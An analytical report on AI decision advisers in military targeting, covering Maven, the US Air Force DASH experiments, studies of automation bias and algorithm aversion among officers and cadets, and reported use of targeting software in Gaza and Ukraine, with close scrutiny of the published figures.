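The enable function lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows. The officer might sort options by arrival time, or set one check to run alongside another instead of after it. Her settings can also hide information in the knowledge base. For example, a filter she set on a quiet Monday may still be hiding reports on Thursday.

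Once the commander has chosen an option, the automate function turns the decision into correctly formatted orders and sends them to the units concerned. The function sends orders just as quickly when they contain a wrong coordinate. CSET also worries that staff will stop checking information because they assume the system has already cross-checked it.

The share function gives other authorised users part of the knowledge base, filtered by secrecy, need and the capacity of their data link. For example, it may turn the officer's target file into a shorter version for an allied headquarters. Language models are well suited to this summarising and editing, but they can hallucinate, producing fluent statements with no basis in the source. They can also drop important details. A summary might say "launcher at the edge of the wood" and leave out that the launcher was only probable and had not been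 seen since dawn. CSET would restrict language models to narrow jobs of this kind, where hallucinations are easier to limit.

The interface function connects the adviser directly to other military systems. The Maven Smart System, for example, receives information about firing units from the program that the US Army and Marine Corps use to command artillery, and sends back targets and fire orders. Nobody has to retype coordinates, which is slow and can cause mistakes, but a person retyping a coordinate might notice that it lies in the middle of a town.

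Each kind of AI needs a different check. An analyst can test a classifier's label by looking at the image again. Staff need to know what an optimiser's model leaves out to test its ranking. They have to compare a language model's summary with the original, which takes up some of the time the summary saved. According to CSET, armed forces generally lack tools that would detect failures in these systems automatically or warn operators when an output is likely to be wrong.

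### Maven and the claim that 20 people replaced 2,000

The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, first tested Maven in August 2020, and it did not go especially well. Soldiers and software engineers then improved the system together in small steps, and by 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025. By early 2026, every US combatant command, the top level of headquarters for military operations, had licences. Several senior headquarters now use Maven's live displays for briefings instead of slides.

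Maven owes much of its reputation to the claim that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET repeats this claim throughout its report, sometimes saying that 20 people accomplish what 2,000 once did and sometimes that the number needed to conduct the targeting cycle fell from 2,000 to 20. These claims differ because a small team could run the whole cycle without matching a large team's wartime output. None of these wordings includes the number of targets, the hours worked or the errors made by either team.

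The comparison counts people on targeting staffs. The 20 are "warfighters", a term that leaves out the engineers who build and maintain the software. The comparison also leaves out work that faster targeting creates elsewhere. CSET points out that artillery units will run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too.

The two teams worked nineteen years apart, and networks, sensors and digital maps improved in that time as well as AI. A fair test would give two similar teams the same targets, data and deadline, and let only one use Maven. A large saving is still plausible, because so much of the older work consists of copying information between spreadsheets and slides. At nearly every command CSET's researchers visited or spoke to, someone joked that Microsoft Office was the main weapon system behind targeting. But the hundredfold figure is a weak basis for forecasts such as CSET's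 suggestion that similar gains are possible in ammunition supply and air planning.

### Planning a day of air strikes

US air planners normally need 72 hours to turn a commander's guidance into a day of flights. Their main product is the air tasking order, which sets where and when each aircraft flies, what it attacks, when it refuels and which radio frequencies it uses. The 72-hour timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and an Air Force manual reaffirmed it in 2024.

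| Stage | Hours before flights begin | Main product | Role CSET sees for an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Directive setting priorities | Not studied |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Ranked target list | Keep one current list for all commands |
| Choosing weapons and allocating aircraft | 48 to 18 | Master attack plan | Gather data for planners; assign and schedule aircraft |
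| Writing orders | 18 to 12 | Air tasking order | Draft orders and versions for allies |
| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | The flights themselves | Not studied; other tools exist |
| Assessment | During and after | Damage assessment | Not studied; Maven already helps |

In recent years, planners have built the target list mostly in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different headquarters. If planners move a building from the target list to the no-strike list because of new information, but someone is still working from yesterday's copy, aircraft may bomb it. A single shared list would reduce that danger without sophisticated AI.

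Optimisation could help most with allocation. Ten aircraft can be paired with ten targets in 3,628,800 ways, before planners add tankers, escorts and weapons. Parcel companies solve similar problems every day, and CSET believes military software could produce a schedule in minutes. With review and revision, the job might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. CSET doubts software can reliably choose weapons and plan individual missions, and would leave those tasks to experienced people.

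The potential benefit is clearer with late changes. The target list locks 36 hours before the flights. Adding a target after that means taking aircraft from another mission, which disrupts refuelling, escorts and timing throughout the plan. A separate process handles unexpected targets, but only with the few aircraft held in reserve. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, was repeatedly frustrated by the wait, as a CSET author saw at the time. Software could work through the consequences of a change and offer planners a few workable versions of the plan.

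These gains are estimates for a system that doesn't exist, and the 12-to-18-hour figure comes from a 2005 dissertation. CSET also says an adviser could speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours, but that total counts overlapping time more than once. The steps span 48 hours, from hour 60 to hour 12. Parcel companies cope with traffic and late orders, but not with enemy attacks on their vans.

### The DASH experiments

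The US Air Force has tested AI advisers for planners in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each round, software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building small tools for one part of battle management, and military crews try the tools in a simulated battle.

In DASH 1, held in April 2025, four company teams and one military team worked with American and Canadian air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft during a fight. The teams' software had to work out which actions towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. The crews first worked through a scenario unaided, then faced similar ones with the software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that their average decision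 time fell to a seventh with the software. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate.

This comparison is the most useful in the series because it tests people both with and without the software. But the crews used the software second, so they may have been faster partly because they had practised. A group that did both scenarios unaided would have shown how much practice helped.

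In DASH 2, that summer, six company teams and one military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for each target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

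Officials described the speed of DASH 2 inconsistently. DefenseScoop quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the series, as saying that recommendations came 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. By those numbers, the software was 120 times faster per batch and 400 times faster per plan, and Breaking Defense (2025) reports the speedup as about 400 times. Claude's ten plans against three is also only slightly more than a threefold increase, far short of thirtyfold. The software was certainly much faster, but none of these multiples reliably measures by how much.

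Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people in DASH 2, so generating 30 times as many options would also mean roughly 30 times as many bad ones. One company's algorithm produced valid recommendations 70% of the time. At that rate, a tool that produced 6,000 solutions would leave 1,800 unworkable ones for somebody to catch. Adjusting the algorithm would have raised the valid share to more than 90%.

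### Testing the 97% figure

In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to whole courses of action. Six company teams and one military team worked with American, British and Canadian operators on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting warship. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and valid, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

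The comparison sets the best tool's 97% against 48% for people in general. The Air Force has not given the average for all the tools or the score of the best human crew. Luck also inflates the best score in a group. If seven equally good tools each produced viable plans 90% of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would be expected to be about 97%. The published accounts omit how many plans the judges scored, who the judges were, whether they knew which plans came from software, and what exactly made a plan viable.

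That kind of luck couldn't produce a gap of 49 percentage points, but the test conditions may explain a good part of it. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that Ohlund deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved the sea, space and electronic warfare. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked under time pressure, with substitutes for the classified networks they normally use, and people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing of about 20 pages that they had read beforehand.

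The winning company had prepared the same briefing for its software by standardising all the data, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance. Its 97% result therefore depended on a good deal of human work done before timing began. In a real crisis, someone would have to prepare new information in the same way, which would add to the total time.

DASH 3 shows that software can outperform tired, hurried people on unfamiliar problems when the relevant facts are in order. This is valuable because wars produce many such problems. It doesn't show that software plans better than an experienced staff doing familiar work, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. If each step succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others,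 and nobody corrected mistakes, only about 67% of plans would get through all 13 steps without a failure.

The published DASH 3 figures compare software with people but don't show how well people did with the software's help, which is what a commander buying an adviser most needs to know. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her experience suggests that a team might do better than people or software alone. But a team could also do worse than the best software if operators make good plans worse or approve bad ones because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

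### Bad plans without hallucinations

Ohlund also said that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3. That seems to conflict with Claude's account of DASH 2, where he said some of the software's plans were not fully viable. His example was matching a target with an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when the sensor may not see through the cloud. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports his view that the errors were subtle and that two weeks was too short to build in all the necessary checks.

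Both statements can be true. A plan that ignores clouds can include a real weapon and a real target, but fail because the software didn't take the weather into account. Henley defines hallucinations more broadly, as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. By that definition, even the best tool in DASH 3 must have had some, since 3% of its plans failed. Ohlund's statement is reassuring only if it means that the software made up no facts. An officer checking for invented aircraft would still miss a plan that used a weapon that doesn't work through cloud.

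DASH 3 was also a poor test of whether developers had fixed the cloud problem. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff manually added effects such as closed airfields and delays. Software that handled these effects correctly, such as by rerouting an aircraft around a closed airfield, might still choose the wrong sensor for a cloudy target.

### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three functions from the earlier rounds in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended actions against a target. Another ranked the weapons or other capabilities best suited to each action. Starting from the top of that ranking, a third added the support that each pairing of action and capability would need. Six companies and a military team supplied the tools, and Space Force members worked alongside Air Force crews.

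Henley (2026) reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that one captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task a week earlier and could now do five or six. Practice during that week may explain some of the gain. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled the previous results. Linking tools saves time but also passes errors from one tool to the next. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time and nobody corrected their errors, the chain would be right about 73% of the time.

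The Air Force held another DASH round in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading a mixed crew. Researchers measured the operators' workload, and software tracked each trial as it ran, so that companies could compare crews with and without their tools. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes the Air Force laboratory's lead scientist on the experiment as saying that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources. Henley gives no figures for speed, validity or workload. Most public information about DASH still comes from press releases and interviews with officers, so outsiders don't have the data they would need to recalculate the results.

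### How ranking and omission shape the choice

Nobody could have read everything the DASH 2 software produced, since 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take nearly 17 hours. Some sorting is unavoidable, and Ohlund said that the tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. This ranking means that the software makes many small choices before a person makes the official decision.

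Suppose the jet would take 12 minutes to strike the missile launcher, the rockets 2 and the drone 30. On a ten-point scale of danger to people nearby, the software gives the jet 3, the rockets 6 and the drone 1. It then calculates a penalty for each option by multiplying the danger score by a weight and adding the number of minutes. The option with the lowest penalty ranks first, so changing the weight can change the recommendation. These numbers are invented, but the method is ordinary.

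| Weight on danger | Jet | Rockets | Drone | Top of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 14 | 32 | Rockets |
| 5 | 27 | 32 | 35 | Jet |
| 10 | 42 | 62 | 40 | Drone |

The facts are the same in every row. The weight reflects how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to make a strike less dangerous. A commander should make that judgment, but a programmer may have set the weight months earlier. With a weight of 10, the drone beats the jet by only two points, so a small error in the estimate of danger would reverse their order. A commander who sees only the ranking on a screen cannot tell how close the two scores were.

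A missing option is harder to notice than a badly ranked one. It may be missing because a sensor detected nothing, because a database wrongly lists a pilot as unqualified or because the screen shows only the top three. In a chain of tools like the one in MASH, an action that the first tool leaves out never gets a weapon or a support plan. Software that lists ways to strike the launcher also won't include watching it for another hour to see where it goes, unless someone designed it to.

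Ohlund accepts that software will do more of this preparation. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he describes a person "on the loop" as someone who makes the final decisions after the computer has made all the recommendations and done the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing". By the usual definition, that person is still in the loop because she makes the final decisions, whether she compares twenty options or accepts the top one of three.

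An adviser could give her more control by showing the scores and weights, listing each rejected option with the reason, and letting her change a weight to see whether the ranking changes. In the launcher example, changing a weight would take seconds and would show her that the choice between rockets, jet and drone depends on how much delay her commander will accept to protect the people nearby.

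## How officers respond to machine advice

An officer who can see the scores behind a ranking still has to decide whether to believe them. She shows automation bias if she relies on the software more than its accuracy warrants, and she may then favour its suggestions even when other evidence contradicts them (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting output that deserves more trust than her own judgment.

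Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. An officer makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong output, for example by recommending a strike on a farm lorry because a classifier labelled it a launcher. US Patriot missile crews made a similar mistake with friendly aircraft in 2003. An officer makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the software gave no prompt, for example by overlooking an unflagged launcher that is visible in the image.

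A single mistake doesn't prove either bias. An officer who follows an adviser that is right 95% of the time will sometimes act on bad advice, and she may still have been right to trust it. Her reliance should match the adviser's record on that kind of task, but she often doesn't know that record.

### What a reviewer adds and what she costs

Suppose an AI adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 20 of the wrong ones but also rejects 38 of the right ones, so the team acts on 30 wrong recommendations and 912 right ones. These numbers are invented. The table shows what happens if only the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer catches changes.

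| Share of wrong recommendations caught | Wrong ones acted on | Right ones acted on | Wrong share of all actions | Correct calls out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 912 | 5.2% | 912 |
| 20% | 40 | 912 | 4.2% | 922 |
| 40% | 30 | 912 | 3.2% | 932 |
| 80% | 10 | 912 | 1.1% | 952 |

A correct call means accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. Without a reviewer, the software would make 950 correct calls. With the reviewer who catches 40% of the errors, the total falls to 932, so by this measure the team would do better without her. She would have to catch 76% of the errors to match the software alone.

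The measure counts bombing a farmhouse as no worse than failing to strike a launcher. The officer prevents 20 wrong actions but also blocks 38 good ones, so she is worth having if a wrong action does at least about twice as much harm as a missed opportunity. That is probably true of most strikes near civilians. In air defence against incoming missiles, wrongly rejecting a recommendation may be the more dangerous mistake.

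If engineers improve the adviser until only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, and the reviewer works exactly as before, she catches 4 of the errors and wrongly rejects about 40 good recommendations. The share of her objections that are justified falls from about one in three to one in eleven. She and her colleagues will notice that she is usually wrong when she objects. She also sees fewer errors, so she has less chance to learn what they look like. If she checks less carefully as a result and catches only 1 of the 10, she misses 90% of the adviser's errors, compared with 60% before.

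The better adviser still does less harm per thousand recommendations, since 9 errors get through instead of 30. But if a headquarters responds to the improvement by asking for 5,000 recommendations, 45 errors would get through, more than the 30 from the worse adviser's 1,000. These figures exclude errors of omission, because a reviewer can't reject a recommendation the software never made.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments outside the military. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while teams tended to gain when they created something, such as a text. Working together also helped when people alone were better than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites the meta-analysis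 as a reason to suspect that soldiers' trust in such teams may amount to over-reliance.

The meta-analysis compared human-AI teams with whichever of the two did better alone. That is a demanding standard, and a headquarters may not know in advance which one will do better. People with AI still did better on average than people without it. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most have little to do with war. But choosing a strike option from a list is a decision task, and the Air Force's DASH figures suggest that software may already be the stronger partner on some planning problems. The meta-analysis found that teams did worse than the better partner alone under those conditions.

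### The aircraft experiment in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people weigh military advice from a machine and from a person. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right.

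Ten real rounds followed, with seven or ten seconds for each answer. In the five easier rounds, something partly obscured the aircraft's features. In the five harder ones, at least one feature was completely hidden. After answering, a participant usually received advice and could keep or change the answer. Chance decided who the adviser was, how the experimenters described it and whether it was right, which produced nine conditions:

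- The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm.
- It had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.
- Its answer was either correct or incorrect. With the two choices above, this makes eight conditions.
- In the ninth, the control, the participant got no advice and no chance to change the answer.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. A human analyst with extensive training persuaded them most often. When the adviser was still in training, participants listened to the AI more than to the human, perhaps because they expected even an unfinished program to do better than a novice. Confident participants changed their answers less often. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

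Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that the chance of switching after AI advice varied with how much people already knew about AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Participants at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of switching. The chance rose to 25% for people with a modest background and fell to 16% at the top. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

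That is a plausible reading of a fairly shallow curve, but switching isn't the same as automation bias, because someone who drops a wrong answer after good advice also switches. The advice was right or wrong at random, so even an adviser described as having "extensive testing" was wrong about half the time. Participants who believed that description and followed the advice acted reasonably, but the experiment would sometimes count their answers as errors.

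### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 the same two researchers and a colleague gave the task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| Measure | Public (702) | Cadets (236) |
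|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice, all rounds | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong, easier rounds | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

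The researchers measured bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. The rates of 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets understate the problem because their denominators include rounds in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. The estimates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets cover only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for differences in AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Judging by their practice scores, the cadets had probably started from the right answer more often, so wrong advice had more chances to mislead them.

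The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less convincing. The researchers conclude that cadets are as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice, and that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the AI was right in about 258 of them. The researchers count 229 rejections of this correct advice. If all of these were real, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer in nearly nine out of ten of those 258 rounds, which is far worse than guessing. In most of the 229, the cadet must have started with the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed. The figures for cadets and the public are similar mainly because the AI was right about half the time for both, so the experiment provides little evidence about algorithm aversion.

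The switching rates have a problem of their own. The tables give 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets across all rounds with advice. The text gives separate rates for each kind of adviser, and they are only about half as high:

| Group | After AI advice | After human advice |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| Cadets | 6.5% | 6.1% |

An overall rate can't be about twice as high as both of its parts, so the tables and the text must count different things. Including the control rounds, where nobody could switch, would lower the public's 23% only to about 20%. Leaving out the harder rounds wouldn't halve it either, since difficulty changed the switching rate by only three or four percentage points in Horowitz and Kahn's original study. About half of the advice was wrong, so the lower rates most likely count only switches to wrong answers. The rates after AI advice are also slightly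 above the 9.0% and 3.9% for the easier rounds, as expected if they also include the harder rounds. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, but the cadets switched less often than the public on either count.

The public took the test in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets took it in 2025, which makes it harder to explain why their results differed. The researchers reply that the task had not changed and that the average person still knows little about AI. But by 2025 many people in their early twenties had used chatbots that state false things with confidence, so civilian students might have become more sceptical as well. The comparison can't separate the effect of West Point from the effect of those three years. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were American and 72% male, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43% male.

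The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better judgment, but their own statistical analysis gives little support for the role of AI exposure. Once the analysis accounted for membership of the West Point group, a person's AI background had no detectable effect on following wrong advice. The cadets' better judgment could come from military training, the year, West Point's selection process or a habit of taking tests seriously.

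### Can cadets stand in for officers?

Cadets have not yet run a staff or ordered a strike. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, suggests in a commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point that an inexperienced leader may defer more to a machine than "an old hand who damn well knows better". He has no measurements to support this opinion, but if he is right, experienced officers would show less automation bias than the cadets did, and perhaps more algorithm aversion.

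Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He varied the features of hypothetical AI systems to estimate how much each one affected the officers' trust. They trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left people some control and came under international oversight. Rank made only a limited difference, which gives some support for generalising from junior people to senior officers. However, the survey measured only the trust officers reported, not how they used AI in practice.

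In an experiment closer to real work, described in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a detailed replica of a targeting adviser and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would do a lot of incidental harm to civilians and their property. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

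The paper calls the pattern algorithm aversion, but it may have been good judgment. Demanding more from software than from human analysts before approving a strike that could kill many civilians is a harmful bias only if the software is at least as reliable as the analysts. The participants knew that nobody would die if they approved and that no commander was waiting for an answer. Their scepticism is evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the machine proposes, but we can't infer from it how the same people would respond to their two-hundredth recommendation in a week.

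The aircraft experiments may understate automation bias for another reason. Participants had to commit to an answer before they received any advice, and people don't like to change their answers. An officer who uses a targeting system usually sees the machine's label first and may never form her own view.

### A robot as moral adviser

Moral advice is harder to score than advice on identifying an aircraft. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes a study in which 62 US military cadets spent three months working on command exercises with an assistant. Of these cadets, 41 were randomly assigned a robot with a humanlike face and 21 a human. Both kinds of assistant did the same work, such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

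At the end, each cadet faced an imagined wartime choice with five options. One option sacrificed all the soldiers to save all the civilians, another did the reverse, and the other three split the deaths between the two groups. The cadets first answered unaided. Their assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians, and they answered again. Finally, the assistant recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths even if more soldiers died, and they answered a third time.

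After the first piece of advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers. The proportion was nearly the same for those advised by the robot (20 of 41) and those advised by the human (10 of 21). When the advice reversed, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answers and 14 with different ones.

The study shows that many cadets held their answers to a question about civilian lives loosely enough for a short written message to change them, and then change them back. It does not show that a robot can persuade half of all young officers to sacrifice civilians. Every cadet received advice, so there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. Repeating a question straight after making a recommendation also hints that a new answer is welcome. And with 21 people in one group, the study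 could easily have missed a moderate difference between robot and human advisers.

The Australian Army Research Centre, however, describes a project that recorded people's decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. The findings suggest that people sometimes give no weight to an AI system's data. The two results may both hold, since cadets answering a questionnaire have time to read the advice and people in a simulated fight may not.

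### What the Vincennes crew did with correct data

Writers on automation often use the USS Vincennes as an example of people rejecting a machine that was right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had just left an airport that military aircraft also used, and the crew mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter.

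The US military's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The data showed the aircraft climbing steadily within a civilian air route and transmitting a civilian identification code, yet members of the crew called out that it was descending towards the ship. The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed. It blamed stress and said that crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

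This case is only a loose example of an officer rejecting machine output. The captain acted on reports from his crew, who had misread or misreported what was on their screens, rather than overruling a correct reading he had seen himself. Aegis supplied measurements for people to interpret and did not recommend holding fire. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read its altitude on a smaller screen, remember the number and compare it with the next one.

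The crew also trusted a machine reading too much. An operator reported a military identification code that the crew associated with F-14s. Investigators thought his equipment had probably picked it up from another aircraft, because he had left it pointed at the airfield after the airliner took off. Both this mistake and the crew's misreading of correct altitude data supported what they already believed, and an expectation of attack explains these errors better than any general attitude to machines.

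The case has a practical lesson for anyone designing an adviser. The inquiry led to a recommendation that the navy look into showing on the large display whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. A crew under fire would be much less likely to misread that one word than a series of numbers.

### Countermeasures and their measured effects

Researchers have proposed many remedies for automation bias but measured the effects of only a few on military users. One is to tell people how thoroughly the adviser has been tested. The West Point cadets responded strongly to this, switching in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in training. The public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. The researchers see the cadets' response as evidence of well-judged trust.

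In their experiment, however, an adviser described as extensively tested was wrong as often as one without that description. If the lower switching rates count only switches to wrong answers, the reassuring description nearly doubled the rate at which cadets followed bad advice. Telling users about testing can help them only if the testing predicts how the adviser will perform in the conditions where they use it.

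The evidence for education is weaker. Among people in the nine-country study who did badly during practice, accuracy in using AI advice rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and didn't teach anyone about it. Those who knew more may also have been more careful or better at the task. A test of education would train half of a group and leave the other half untrained.

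In the moral-adviser study, opposing advice moved 28 of the 30 cadets whom the first advice had moved, which suggests that a second opinion can have a strong effect. But the effect depended on the order of the advice. If the recommendation to protect civilians had come first, more cadets might have ended up sacrificing civilians. *Robots in the moral loop* therefore recommends that software present competing values side by side, though the study did not test that arrangement.

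War on the Rocks (2026) similarly proposes that targeting doctrine require software to show alternative targets and uncertainty, even when that takes longer. The idea is sensible and would also address some errors of omission, but the article reports no measured effect, and the change would give reviewers more to read.

In the second part of the Israeli experiment, participants received a more detailed explanation of each recommendation. Shereshevsky reports that this eliminated the gap in approval between strikes proposed by software and those proposed by human officers. According to the abstract, explanations also encouraged people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. This is the best evidence so far that the design of a screen can change how soldiers treat an AI adviser. However, the change was in participants' willingness to approve strikes, and we can't tell whether they also made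 better decisions without knowing which strikes they should have approved.

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the best designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding. An explanation may persuade a reviewer to accept bad advice as well as good. Suppose that, in the invented example, adding explanations cuts the number of good recommendations she rejects from 38 to 19, but also cuts the number of wrong ones she catches from 20 to 15. The team's correct calls rise from 932 to 946, but it acts on five more wrong recommendations.

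## AI advisers in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Officers have used AI advisers to choose real targets in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. The evidence about how they did so comes mostly from anonymous officials, government statements and journalists. No armed force has released records showing what its software recommended and how long anyone spent checking it.

### Gaza: scores for people, proposals for buildings

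Israel's military has used two AI advisers to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates people. The fullest account of Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They said Lavender scored nearly every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely that person was to be a militant. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

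An officer then had to approve each name. Abraham's sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. They said the army allowed this after staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong.

The Israeli military denied the central claims in a statement to The Guardian in April 2024. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently. The disagreement is partly about wording, since a database can also hold scores. The two accounts of human review are harder to reconcile, because nobody can examine a target independently in 20 seconds. Both could still be accurate for different units or different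 weeks of the war.

Later reporting put more of the blame on the rules commanders set. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) judge that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. They make this point in a footnote to a paper on another subject, citing a 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin rather than their own investigation. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike.

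The confidence threshold a commander sets can matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program scores 1,000 people above 90, and 50 of them are not militants. It scores another 2,000 between 70 and 90, and 600 of them are not militants. With a threshold of 90, 5% of the names on the commander's list are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 70, with the same data and program, produces a list of 3,000 names, of which 650, or about 22%, are wrong.

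Much less is public about how officers reviewed the Gospel's proposals. The Israeli military has said it wants a complete match between the software's recommendation and a person's own identification of the target, but it has not published how often the two matched or how long the person took.

### Ukraine: mostly a shared map

Ukraine's best-known system, Delta, mainly shares data. A drone crew that spots a Russian howitzer can mark the gun's position in Delta. The mark then appears on the screens of other units with access, alongside reports from satellites, ground sensors and other troops. An artillery commander who sees the mark can decide to fire. Her gunners may then calculate their aim with Kropyva, a mapping application that runs on a tablet.

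Another program, GisArta, comes closer to giving advice. It compares the target's position with those of the available guns and proposes which should fire. Kahn and colleagues describe all three systems as tools that consolidate and search sensor data and also provide algorithmic recommendations. Ukrainian units also use image recognition to pick out vehicles in drone video. But most of the benefit seems to come from quickly passing reports from the people who can see a target to the people who can hit it, which would be valuable even without recommendations.

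The decision to fire rests with the unit's commander or fire-control staff. According to press accounts, GisArta cut the time between sighting a target and firing on it from about 20 minutes to about one. That time includes finding a free gun and passing on coordinates, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the target. The figure comes largely from Ukrainians with good reason to promote the system, and outsiders have no comparable measurements from units without it.

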